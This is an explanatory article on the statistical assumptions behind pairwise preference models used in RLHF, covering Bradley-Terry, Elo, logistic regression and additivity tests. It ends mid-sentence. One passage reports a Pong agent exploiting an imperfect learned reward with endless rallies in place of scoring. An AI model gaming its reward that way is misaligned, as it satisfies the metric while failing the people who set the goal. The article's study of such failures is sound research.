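# Statistical assumptions of the pairwise preference models used to train AI systems

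## How comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output when nobody can write down a rule for what counts as good. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and developers still use it to turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of "post-training", the work that follows a model's initial training on web text. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and they reward correct solutions to problems that a computer can check. RLHF covers the remaining qualities, such as tone, clarity and tact, which can only be tested by whether people like the result.

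A judge usually reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Most methods then convert these picks into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that also underlies chess ratings. The meaning of those numbers depends on the model's assumptions.

### Why people compare instead of grading

People find it hard to grade responses consistently, though a grade seems to hold more information than a choice. In an example from the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, yet still confidently pick the more accurate of two responses. Raters also use scales differently, so one person's 7 is another's 5. A choice between two responses removes that difference, because the same person judges both.

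Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons for this reason in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between two video clips, each lasting one to two seconds. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such choices, made in less than an hour.

The researchers also tested how switching from scores to comparisons affects learning when human inconsistency plays no part, using a program that knew the true reward to supply either exact scores or comparisons. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that they were hard for a network to predict directly. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. The case for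 comparisons therefore rests partly on human psychology and partly on their sometimes being easier to learn from.

The drawback is that a comparison is only relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct. If both responses are wrong, the label marks the less bad one.

### What a preference dataset contains

The basic record is a preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that the judge preferred. In symbols, a dataset of $N$ pairs is

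$$D=\{(x_i,\,y_i^+,\,y_i^-)\}_{i=1}^{N},$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^+$ the preferred response and $y_i^-$ the rejected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a dataset may also hold longer rankings, numerical ratings or written critiques, but that pairs remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into probability models of choice. Some developers collect more detail than they use. In early work at Anthropic, judges marked how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-point scale, and the researchers then reduced each answer to a plain "this one" before training.

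*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, whose training method the company later used for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the comparison dataset covered some 33,000 training prompts. To save time, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at once. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs.

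Two contractors who saw the same pair agreed 72.6% of the time. In a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, the figure was 77.3%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, some from differences in taste, and some from habits that have little to do with quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions labelers who favour longer responses, or confident but wrong ones.

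Because judges disagree, preference models use a preference probability, the chance that a judge drawn from the labelling population prefers one given response to another. If every InstructGPT pair had the same preference probability and two judges chose independently, an agreement rate of 72.6% would put that probability at about 0.84. Real pairs range from near coin-flips to near certainties. Judges can also be language models, which now supply many of the labels, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

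### Stage one: fitting the reward model

Standard RLHF has two stages after the comparisons are collected. In the first, developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, the score (or reward) $r(x,y)$. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs one number.

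Nobody has told the network what the right scores are, since the data hold only choices. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. It sets the preference probability equal to the logistic function of the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. The gap equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. A large gap therefore means that nearly all judges agree, not that they feel strongly. If every judge slightly prefers one response, the model gives the two responses very different scores.

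Training then follows the principle of maximum likelihood: choose the scores under which the observed labels were most probable. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign and averaging gives a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

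Suppose the network scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one. It then assigns the actual label a probability of 0.88, and the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it instead scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13. Each training step raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The change is large when the network had the pair badly wrong and very small when it already predicted the label with confidence.

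### Stage two: raising the reward

In stage two, the reward model replaces the judges. The language model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage needs prompts but no new labels. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this stage for InstructGPT.

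Without correction, this process tends to go wrong because the reward model is only an estimate, and its scores are unreliable for responses outside the range it learned from. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

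Their remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent changed. Language-model developers commonly add a restraint, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and search for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

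$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, then with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty subtracts $0.1 \ln 10 \approx 0.23$ from that response's reward. Because the objective balances reward against distance from the reference policy, the sizes of the score gaps matter in this stage as well as the order of the scores. A 2-point lead justifies a much larger departure from the reference policy than a 0.2-point lead.

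Some later methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) among them, train the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

### The zero point is arbitrary

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparison data cannot determine their absolute level. If three responses to one prompt have scores of 2, 1 and 0, adding 100 to each score leaves the predicted preference probabilities unchanged.

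| Comparison | Gap with scores 2, 1, 0 | Gap with scores 102, 101, 100 | Preference probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| A over C | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |

Adding the same constant to the scores of responses A, B and C leaves every predicted probability unchanged, and therefore the loss, so no number of comparisons among them could favour one set of scores over the other. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* proves, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If a poem scores 5 and a piece of code written for a different prompt scores 3, that is therefore no evidence that the poem is the better response. The overall level of the scores for each prompt comes from how the network generalises, not from the judges' choices.

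The constant doesn't matter in stage two either. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt raises every policy's average reward on that prompt by 100, so the same policy remains the best. Developers choose the constant for convenience. For example, OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the example answers written by its contractors scored 0 on average.

Doubling all three scores would raise the predicted chance that A beats B from 0.73 to 0.88, and in stage two it would have the same effect as halving $\beta$.

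### Where the model came from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone showed how to place handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale of excellence using only the proportion of judgments that favoured one over another. He assumed that a specimen's perceived excellence varies between occasions along a normal curve, and he noted that the scale's origin is arbitrary. Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players in which, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) describes it, the chance of winning is proportional to a player's strength. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with strength equal to $e^{r}$. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who arrived at it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth,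 2023). In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same rule, extended to choices among any number of options, from an axiom about how people choose. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues brought this work into modern deep learning by fitting a neural network's rewards to human choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. They likened those rewards to Elo ratings, the standard ratings in chess.

### Chess players and responses

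Preference models resemble chess ratings in their formula but not in their data. A chess federation rates a limited set of players, and an established player has a long record of games against many opponents. Thurstone's method similarly relied on judges comparing each pair often enough to give a meaningful proportion who preferred one item to the other.

One use of the model in AI does resemble this. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people vote between the answers of two unnamed language models, and each "player" is an entire language model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

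In reward modelling, each item being compared is a single response to a single prompt. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset with $N$ responses has only $N/2$ comparisons. Each response is therefore compared only once, and its observed proportion of wins is either 0 or 1. InstructGPT's rankings compared each response with three to eight others, all to the same prompt, so the data formed some 33,000 separate groups of at most nine responses.

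A chess federation rates players who have already played, but a reward model has to score responses that no judge has seen, because the policy keeps writing new ones. Sun and colleagues compare this to a sports analyst who must rate a new team before its first match, using what is known about the team, such as its line-up or funding. A reward model similarly computes the score from the words of the prompt and the response, so a judgment about one response also shifts the scores of others that the network represents in a similar way. Statisticians had worked out a simple version of this by 1973, in which scores were weighted sums of known features. The neural network replaces the weighted sum with a far more flexible function, and the usefulness of its scores for new responses depends almost entirely on how well that function generalises.

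Reading a fitted score as a measure of what judges prefer requires four assumptions. First, each response to a prompt has a single score, and these scores account for every comparison among the responses. Second, the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is a logistic function of only the difference between their scores. Third, the labels are independent of one another once the scores are known. Fourth, the dataset contains enough comparisons, between the right responses, to determine the scores.

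## Why Bradley-Terry, Elo and logistic regression are one model

Chess ratings rest on much the same four assumptions as reward models. So does logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, when its data are comparisons. All three use the same formula in different units, but the fitting differs. Chess federations adjust ratings as results arrive, while statisticians usually fit all the results together.

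### Strengths, scores and Elo points

In its oldest form the model gives each player $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and sets the chance of winning equal to that player's share of the combined strength:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. To reach the formula used in reward models, write each strength as an exponential, $s_i=e^{r_i}$, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$:

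$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

Strengths of 3 and 1 become scores of 1.10 and 0, and $\sigma(1.10)$ is again 0.75.

The rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess stretches these scores and moves their zero point. An Elo rating is $R_i=c+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,r_i$, where $c$ is any constant and $400/\ln 10$ is about 173.7. Substituting this into the logistic function turns the powers of $e$ into powers of 10:

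$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

The number 400 is a convention that makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of 10 to 1. The additive constant is also a convention. In chess, it comes from fixing the ratings of some historical players, which happens to put most ratings in the thousands (Király and Qian, 2017, *Modelling Competitive Sports*). For language models, Kargi and Salinas (2026) set it at 1500 in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*.

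| Elo lead | Score gap | Odds of winning | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 4.61 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |

### One row per comparison

Logistic regression predicts the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs. When it is applied to comparisons, each player has a column in the input table and each comparison has a row. The row holds +1 for the player listed first, −1 for the player listed second and 0 for everyone else.

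| Comparison | A | B | C | Predicted log-odds that the first player wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | −1 | 0 | $r_A-r_B$ |
| B against C | 0 | +1 | −1 | $r_B-r_C$ |
| C against A | −1 | 0 | +1 | $r_C-r_A$ |

The estimated regression weights are the Bradley-Terry scores. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this layout in *SciArena*, a site where researchers vote on AI-written answers to scientific questions. Their table has 47 columns, one per language model, and more than 20,000 votes.

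Regressions normally include an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. In a pairwise comparison, it would be a fixed bonus for whoever is listed first. Király and Qian use it for home advantage in football, and it could also capture a judge's habit of favouring the first response shown. The plain Bradley-Terry model has no intercept, so swapping the two players turns a probability of $p$ into $1-p$.

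Every row of the design matrix sums to zero, so adding the same constant to every player's score leaves the predictions unchanged. An analyst can choose a zero point by fixing one player's score at zero, or by adding a small penalty on large scores, as Kargi and Salinas do.

For each row, the regression looks up two scores in a table and subtracts one from the other. The reward model of stage one keeps the same loss but replaces the table with a neural network that computes $r(x,y)$ from the text. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, show that with a table of scores the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a fitting method cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. A neural network's loss has no such guarantee, and two training runs on the same labels can end with different scores.

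### Elo's update is a training step

After each game, Elo's system moves both ratings by $K$ times the difference between the result and the expected result. Elo offered no proof that this was the right correction. Király and Qian quote his remark that "the logic of the equation is evident without algebraic demonstration". A short derivation, however, connects the correction to maximum likelihood.

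Let $S$ be 1 if $i$ beats $j$ and 0 if $i$ loses, and let $p=\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ be the predicted chance of a win. The log-likelihood of this one result is

$$\ell=S\log p+(1-S)\log(1-p).$$

The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, so the derivatives come out very simply:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_i}=S(1-p)-(1-S)p=S-p,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r_j}=-(S-p).$$

Gradient ascent raises the likelihood by moving each score a small step along its derivative. With step size $\eta$, the winner's score rises by $\eta(1-p)$ and the loser's falls by the same amount. Converting to Elo points multiplies the step by $400/\ln 10$:

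$$R_i\leftarrow R_i+K(S-p),\qquad R_j\leftarrow R_j-K(S-p),\qquad K=\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\eta.$$

This is Elo's rule. It is *stochastic* gradient ascent because each step uses a single game instead of the whole record. Tang and colleagues give 10 to 40 as the usual range for $K$, which corresponds to a step size of about 0.06 to 0.23.

A player rated 1200 who meets one rated 1100 has an expected result of 0.64. With $K=32$, a win adds $32\times(1-0.64)\approx 11.5$ points to the favourite's rating, and a loss subtracts about 20.5. If the favourite wins 64% of such games, the gains and losses cancel on average.

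Reward-model training uses the same correction. One labelled pair pushes the network's parameters in the direction

$$(1-p)\,\big[\nabla r(x,y^+)-\nabla r(x,y^-)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model had given to the actual label and $\nabla r$ is the direction in parameter space that raises a response's score fastest. In chess the correction moves two ratings, whereas in a network it moves parameters that all responses share.

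### Where Elo and a batch fit part ways

The equivalence covers the formula and the direction of each step, but not the final scores. A batch fit finds the scores that best explain all the results together, so the order of the results doesn't matter. Elo takes one step per game and doesn't revisit earlier games. With a fixed $K$, later games count more than earlier ones.

The order of the games can have a large effect on Elo ratings. Suppose two players start level, with $K=32$, and A wins the first ten games and B wins the next ten. Elo then puts B about 130 points ahead and predicts that B will win the next game with probability 0.68. If the order is reversed, A leads by 130 points. A batch fit rates them equal in both cases, since each won ten games.

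Which answer is better depends on whether the players changed. If B trained in the meantime, B is probably the stronger player now, and the batch fit has averaged B's earlier and current strength. Chess federations want ratings that follow such changes. The order of real chess games does carry information. Tang and colleagues recomputed Elo ratings from a year of online games in 100 random orders, and the ratings from the true order differed clearly from the shuffled ones.

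Language models are a different kind of player, which is why their leaderboards abandoned the online method. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) launched *Chatbot Arena* with Elo ratings in May 2023, but the ratings proved unstable. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes the site's demonstration that replaying the same votes in reverse order shifted the models' ratings substantially. The organisers, LMSYS, tried tuning $K$, and then averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. Averaging steadied the ratings, but the spread across orderings gave confidence intervals that were too wide, because it measured the online method's sensitivity to vote order.

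LMSYS switched to a batch Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023 and explained why in its second *Chatbot Arena* post (2023). The website holds every vote in one place, so it doesn't need the kind of rule a chess federation does, which players around the world can apply game by game. A model with fixed weights also doesn't improve with practice, unlike a chess player. The new ratings and rankings were almost the same as the averaged ones, and the main gain was in the confidence intervals.

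The switch made explicit the assumption that a model's strength is fixed, so LMSYS had to list two versions of GPT-4 separately instead of pooling their votes. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the March version against the June one. LMSYS could not rule out that the gap came from a change in the voters rather than in the model. It also warned that companies can alter a hosted model without notice.

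Other leaderboards followed. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, ranked 30 models in ten Indian languages and chose a batch fit because its results don't depend on the order of the comparisons. Kargi and Salinas (2026) call the batch fit standard practice. So an "Elo rating" on such a leaderboard is usually a Bradley-Terry score in Elo's units, not the output of Elo's update.

### Random errors that produce the curve

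Economists and psychologists derive the logistic curve from a model of judgment called random utility. Each time a judge compares two responses, they perceive response $i$ as having quality $U_i=r_i+\varepsilon_i$, its score plus a random error, and pick whichever response seems better. Response $i$ beats response $j$ when $\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_i$ is smaller than $r_i-r_j$. The link function, which turns a score difference into a win probability, is therefore the cumulative distribution function of $\varepsilon_j-\varepsilon_i$.

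Bradley-Terry follows if the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail that statisticians use for extremes such as a year's highest flood. The probability that a Gumbel error falls below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. To find the chance that $i$ wins, take each possible value $u$ of $U_i$, multiply its density by the chance that $U_j$ falls below it, and add up:

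$$P(i \succ j)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u-r_i)}\exp\!\big(-e^{-u}(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})\big)\,du.$$

Substituting $t=e^{-u}$ leaves an elementary integral,

$$P(i \succ j)=e^{r_i}\int_0^{\infty}e^{-t(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})}\,dt=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}},$$

which is the ratio of strengths again.

Thurstone's model has the same derivation, but with normal errors. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, so the link function becomes $\Phi\big((r_i-r_j)/(\tau\sqrt2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of each error.

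Gumbel errors are sufficient to derive the logistic curve, but not necessary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves the result from a weaker premise, that the difference between the two perceived qualities follows a logistic distribution centred on $r_i-r_j$, with a scale of 1. Király and Qian go further and consider the Gumbel errors dispensable, because nobody observes them and their odd shape seems to have been chosen to produce the desired result. This is a fair objection to treating the derivation as evidence for the model, but the derivation still shows what a user of the logistic curve assumes if judges do work this way, including that errors have the same spread for every response. Whether real judges' errors have this form is an empirical question.

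### How much the choice of curve matters

The units of a score are arbitrary, so a fair comparison requires rescaling the normal curve to fit the logistic one as closely as possible. Dividing the score gap by 1.702 before applying $\Phi$ brings the curves within one percentage point of each other everywhere. They are nearly identical in the middle, but in the tails a small difference in probability can be a large relative difference in the predicted rate of upsets.

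| Score gap | Logistic | Normal | Upsets, logistic | Upsets, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 1 in 3.7 | 1 in 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 1 in 8.4 | 1 in 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 1 in 56 | 1 in 107 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9998 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4,700 |

The choice between a logistic and a normal curve hardly matters for close contests. Agreement among InstructGPT's labellers suggests an average preference probability of roughly 0.84, well inside the range where the curves coincide. Tang and colleagues also found mostly small differences in predictive performance between Glicko, a relative of Elo with a logistic curve, and TrueSkill, a similar system with a normal curve. TrueSkill predicted better on five datasets and Glicko on three.

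The tails matter when a pair is mislabelled. If a judge mistakenly prefers a response that the model scores 6 points lower, the logistic curve limits the resulting gradient on the score gap to 1, while the normal curve gives a gradient of about 2.2. Careless labels therefore have less effect on a Bradley-Terry model. The tails also matter in stage two of RLHF, which uses the size of score gaps. A preference that 99.9% of judges share becomes a gap of 6.9 under the logistic curve and 5.3 under the normal one, so the choice of curve affects how far the policy moves to satisfy a near-unanimous preference.

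### Elo's predictions when the model is false

Tang and colleagues tested whether real contests follow the Bradley-Terry model. They used records from seven games, including chess, Go, tennis and StarCraft, and 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. For most datasets, they split the contests at random, fitted ratings on one half, and added those ratings as extra inputs to a Bradley-Terry fit on the other half. If the model were true, any improvement in fit would be due to chance. The extra inputs improved the fit by more than chance would explain, except for Chatbot Arena and the card game Hearthstone. A second version of the test, designed to detect cyclic patterns of wins, rejected the model for those two as well.

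Rejecting the model on a dataset this large shows that the data depart from it, but the departure may be small. Users care about how much less accurate it makes the predictions, and two studies seem at first to disagree on that.

In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) found that Elo's predictions become much less accurate when games contain cycles. They built artificial games whose log-odds mixed a pure Elo pattern with a cyclic, rock-paper-scissors pattern, hid 20% of the win probabilities and used each method to predict them. On the pure Elo game, Elo's error was almost zero. When the cyclic pattern made up a quarter of the mixture, its typical error was about 10 percentage points, and on the fully cyclic game it was about 28. A system that gave each player four numbers instead of one cut the error on the quarter-cyclic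 game to under 3 points.

Tang and colleagues instead had each system predict real contests one after another, learning as it went. On seven of the eight datasets, Elo or one of its two relatives predicted better than the systems that use several numbers per player or a separate win rate for every pair. Plain Elo lost narrowly to the several-number system on chess and Go. The more complex systems clearly won on Hearthstone, which had only 27 players and thousands of games for each.

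The two findings are consistent because they concern different amounts of data. Bertrand and colleagues gave every method the win probabilities for most pairs, whereas real records contain only a few noisy wins and losses. Tang and colleagues split a system's total prediction loss into the loss that the best fixed set of parameters would have incurred and the extra loss, called regret, from having to learn those parameters along the way. A false model raises the first part and a complicated model raises the second, since a separate win rate for each pair of 129 players means learning 8,256 numbers instead of 129. Without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is true, they prove that Elo with a step size that shrinks over time has an average regret per game of at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$, for $N$ players and $T$ games.

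Simulations supported this. With 100,000 games among 1,000 players, Elo predicted better than the richer systems even though the data violated its assumptions. With the same number of games among 100 players, the richer systems could overtake it. Chatbot Arena was an exception, because added complexity didn't help even with plenty of votes per model. The best Bradley-Terry fit in hindsight was nearly as good as the best richer fit, so the departure from the model, though real, is small. This is reassuring about ratings of whole language models, but it is weaker evidence about scores for single responses, where the data are far sparser and a neural network supplies the scores.

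A model can predict well on average and still rank players incorrectly. At the best fit to all the games at once, the derivatives $S-p$ sum to zero for each player, so each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. If everyone plays everyone equally often, the fitted scores therefore rank players by average win rate, whether or not the model is true.

Bertrand and colleagues give a three-player example in which an Elo fit ranks the wrong player first. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the best in the sense that they are favoured against everyone. But player 2 has a higher average win rate, 70% compared with 55%, so the fit rates player 2 about 77 points higher and predicts that player 1 will win only 39% of the games between them. This happens because the win rates violate additivity, the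 requirement that log-odds sum along a chain of comparisons.

An uneven schedule can do more damage. In an example from Tang and colleagues, five players have a clear order of strength, and player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of their games. But the two never meet in the data. Player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time, while player 2 plays the strongest player and a middling one. The batch fit puts player 3 ahead by 3.7 score units, or about 640 Elo points, which gives player 3 a 98% chance of beating player 2. With 10,000 simulated games, the two players' confidence intervals were narrow and far apart. More games on the same schedule would narrow the intervals further without correcting the ranking.

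## What it takes for one score to explain every comparison

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one score per response accounts for every comparison. This requires much more than that people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. A group of judges can violate the assumption even when each judge fits the model perfectly.

### A consistent order is not enough

Suppose judges prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$, so A's score must be 0.85 above B's and B's must be 0.85 above C's. A then leads C by 1.69, and the model predicts that judges will choose A over C 84.5% of the time. If they choose A only 75% of the time, the order A, B, C still agrees with every majority, but no three scores reproduce the three percentages.

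Additivity fails here. Transitivity is a weaker property, and it has weak and strong forms. The weak form requires only that A beat C more often than not. The strong form requires A's win rate over C to be at least 70%, the rate in each of the other two comparisons. The table shows four possible results for A against C.

| A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
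| 84.5% | holds | holds | holds |
| 75% | holds | holds | fails |
| 60% | holds | fails | fails |
| 45% | fails | fails | fails |

Only the last row contains a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rarity of cycles in people's preferences is therefore weak evidence that the Bradley-Terry model is true.

Thurstone's normal curve doesn't fit the 75% result either, since it would require 85.3%. A custom link function could fit all three numbers, but it would have to rise from 70% to only 75% when the score gap doubles, far flatter than either standard curve.

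### The triangle test

There is an exact test for additivity. Write $f(y,y')$ for the log-odds that judges prefer $y$ to $y'$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that scores can reproduce all the preference probabilities if and only if, for every three responses,

$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)=0.$$

If each term is a difference between two scores, the sum is zero because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Conversely, if the condition holds, we can pick any response $y_0$ as a reference point and define the score of $y$ as $s(y)=f(y,y_0)$. The condition for the triangle $y,y',y_0$ then rearranges to $f(y,y')=s(y)-s(y')$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

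In the 70-70-75 example the sum is $0.85+0.85-1.10\approx 0.60$. In the three-player example from Bertrand and colleagues, where the Elo fit ranked the wrong player first, it is 2.94. Wills and colleagues square this sum, average it over random triples of responses, and call the result the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the model holds. When it isn't zero, a larger neural network doesn't help, because the network still outputs one number per response. The test assumes that swapping the two responses on the screen doesn't affect the judges, and that no preference is unanimous, since a probability of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds.

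Real datasets leave many pairs uncompared. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the condition for this case in terms of a comparison graph, whose points are responses and whose links are the pairs that judges compared. Scores that fit the comparisons exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop. A graph without loops always meets this condition. If judges compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, two score gaps can match any two percentages, and the 84.5% for A over C is only an extrapolation.

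Much reward-model data looks like this, because each response in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison and the graph consists of separate links. Such data can neither support nor contradict additivity.

### Pooled judges break additivity without a cycle

A preference probability describes a population of judges who care about different things. Suppose half the judges give responses A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0 and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The other half are indifferent and choose at random. The first group prefers A to B 88% of the time and the second 50%, so the judges as a whole prefer A to B 69% of the time.

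| Comparison | Judges with scores 4, 2, 0 | Indifferent judges | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| B over C | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| A over C | 98% | 50% | 74% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two pooled figures imply that A is chosen over C 83% of the time, but the actual figure is 74%. It could never exceed 75%, however good A was, because a quarter of all choices are coin-flips that go to C. The model's probability, by contrast, can get arbitrarily close to 100%. The mixture breaks additivity even though each group fits the model exactly and everyone who has a preference agrees on the order.

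*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot, in general, represent a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. There are exceptions. Suppose half the judges score three responses 2, 1, 0 and the other half score them 0, 1, 2. Every pooled preference is then 50%, and three equal scores fit these data perfectly, although no judge regards the responses as equal. So a dataset that passes the triangle test may still come from people who disagree sharply.

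### What anonymous pairs leave undetermined

When nobody records who judged what, pooled pairwise labels don't contain enough information to recover the groups of judges behind them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows how much is missing even for a single pair. An even split could come from judges who each waver between the responses, from two firm camps of equal size, or from judges who consider the responses tied and pick one because the form requires it. All three populations produce the same labels, so no statistical method can tell them apart, however much data is collected. Yet wavering calls for averaging over more labels, firm camps might justify a separate model for each, and ties are a reason to ask a different question.

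Asking the same judge twice separates the first two cases. Saravanan and colleagues code the two possible answers as +1 and −1, and define persistent disagreement $\tau$ as the variance, across judges, of each judge's average answer. They prove that

$$P(\text{two judges disagree})-P(\text{one judge disagrees with themselves})=\tau/2.$$

When judges split evenly into two firm camps, two judges disagree half the time and a judge never changes their answer, so $\tau=1$. If every judge is equally likely to give either answer each time, two judges still disagree half the time, but a judge also changes their answer half the time, so $\tau=0$. The result assumes that a given judge's two answers are independent, so judges who remember their first answer will look firmer than they are. Detecting ties also requires a "no preference" button. The paper checks these results only on simulated data.

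It is also impossible to tell from anonymous pairs which response has the higher average score across judges. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, nine judges in ten score the second response 0.5 points above the first, and the tenth finds it offensive and scores it 10.5 points below. Judges then choose the second response 56% of the time, although its average score is 0.6 points lower. They would also choose it 56% of the time if everyone scored it 0.24 points higher, so the labels can't distinguish the two populations, even though their average scores rank the responses in opposite orders. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, for any continuous link function.

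Richer data can avoid this problem. According to Raheja and Pochhi's survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying the types of judge requires rankings of at least three responses. Unlike separate anonymous pairs, a ranking links several choices to one person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work in which Chidambaram and colleagues argue for three-way feedback instead of two-way labels. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that the time each judge takes can reveal the population's average preference if choices follow a particular model of how evidence builds up and all judges are equally cautious.

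### What the fit finds when the model is false

Training doesn't stop or raise an alarm when additivity fails. It still returns scores, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify which ones. Take a pair that judges decide in favour of the first response with probability $p$, and let $q$ be the model's prediction. The average loss on that pair is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which splits into two parts:

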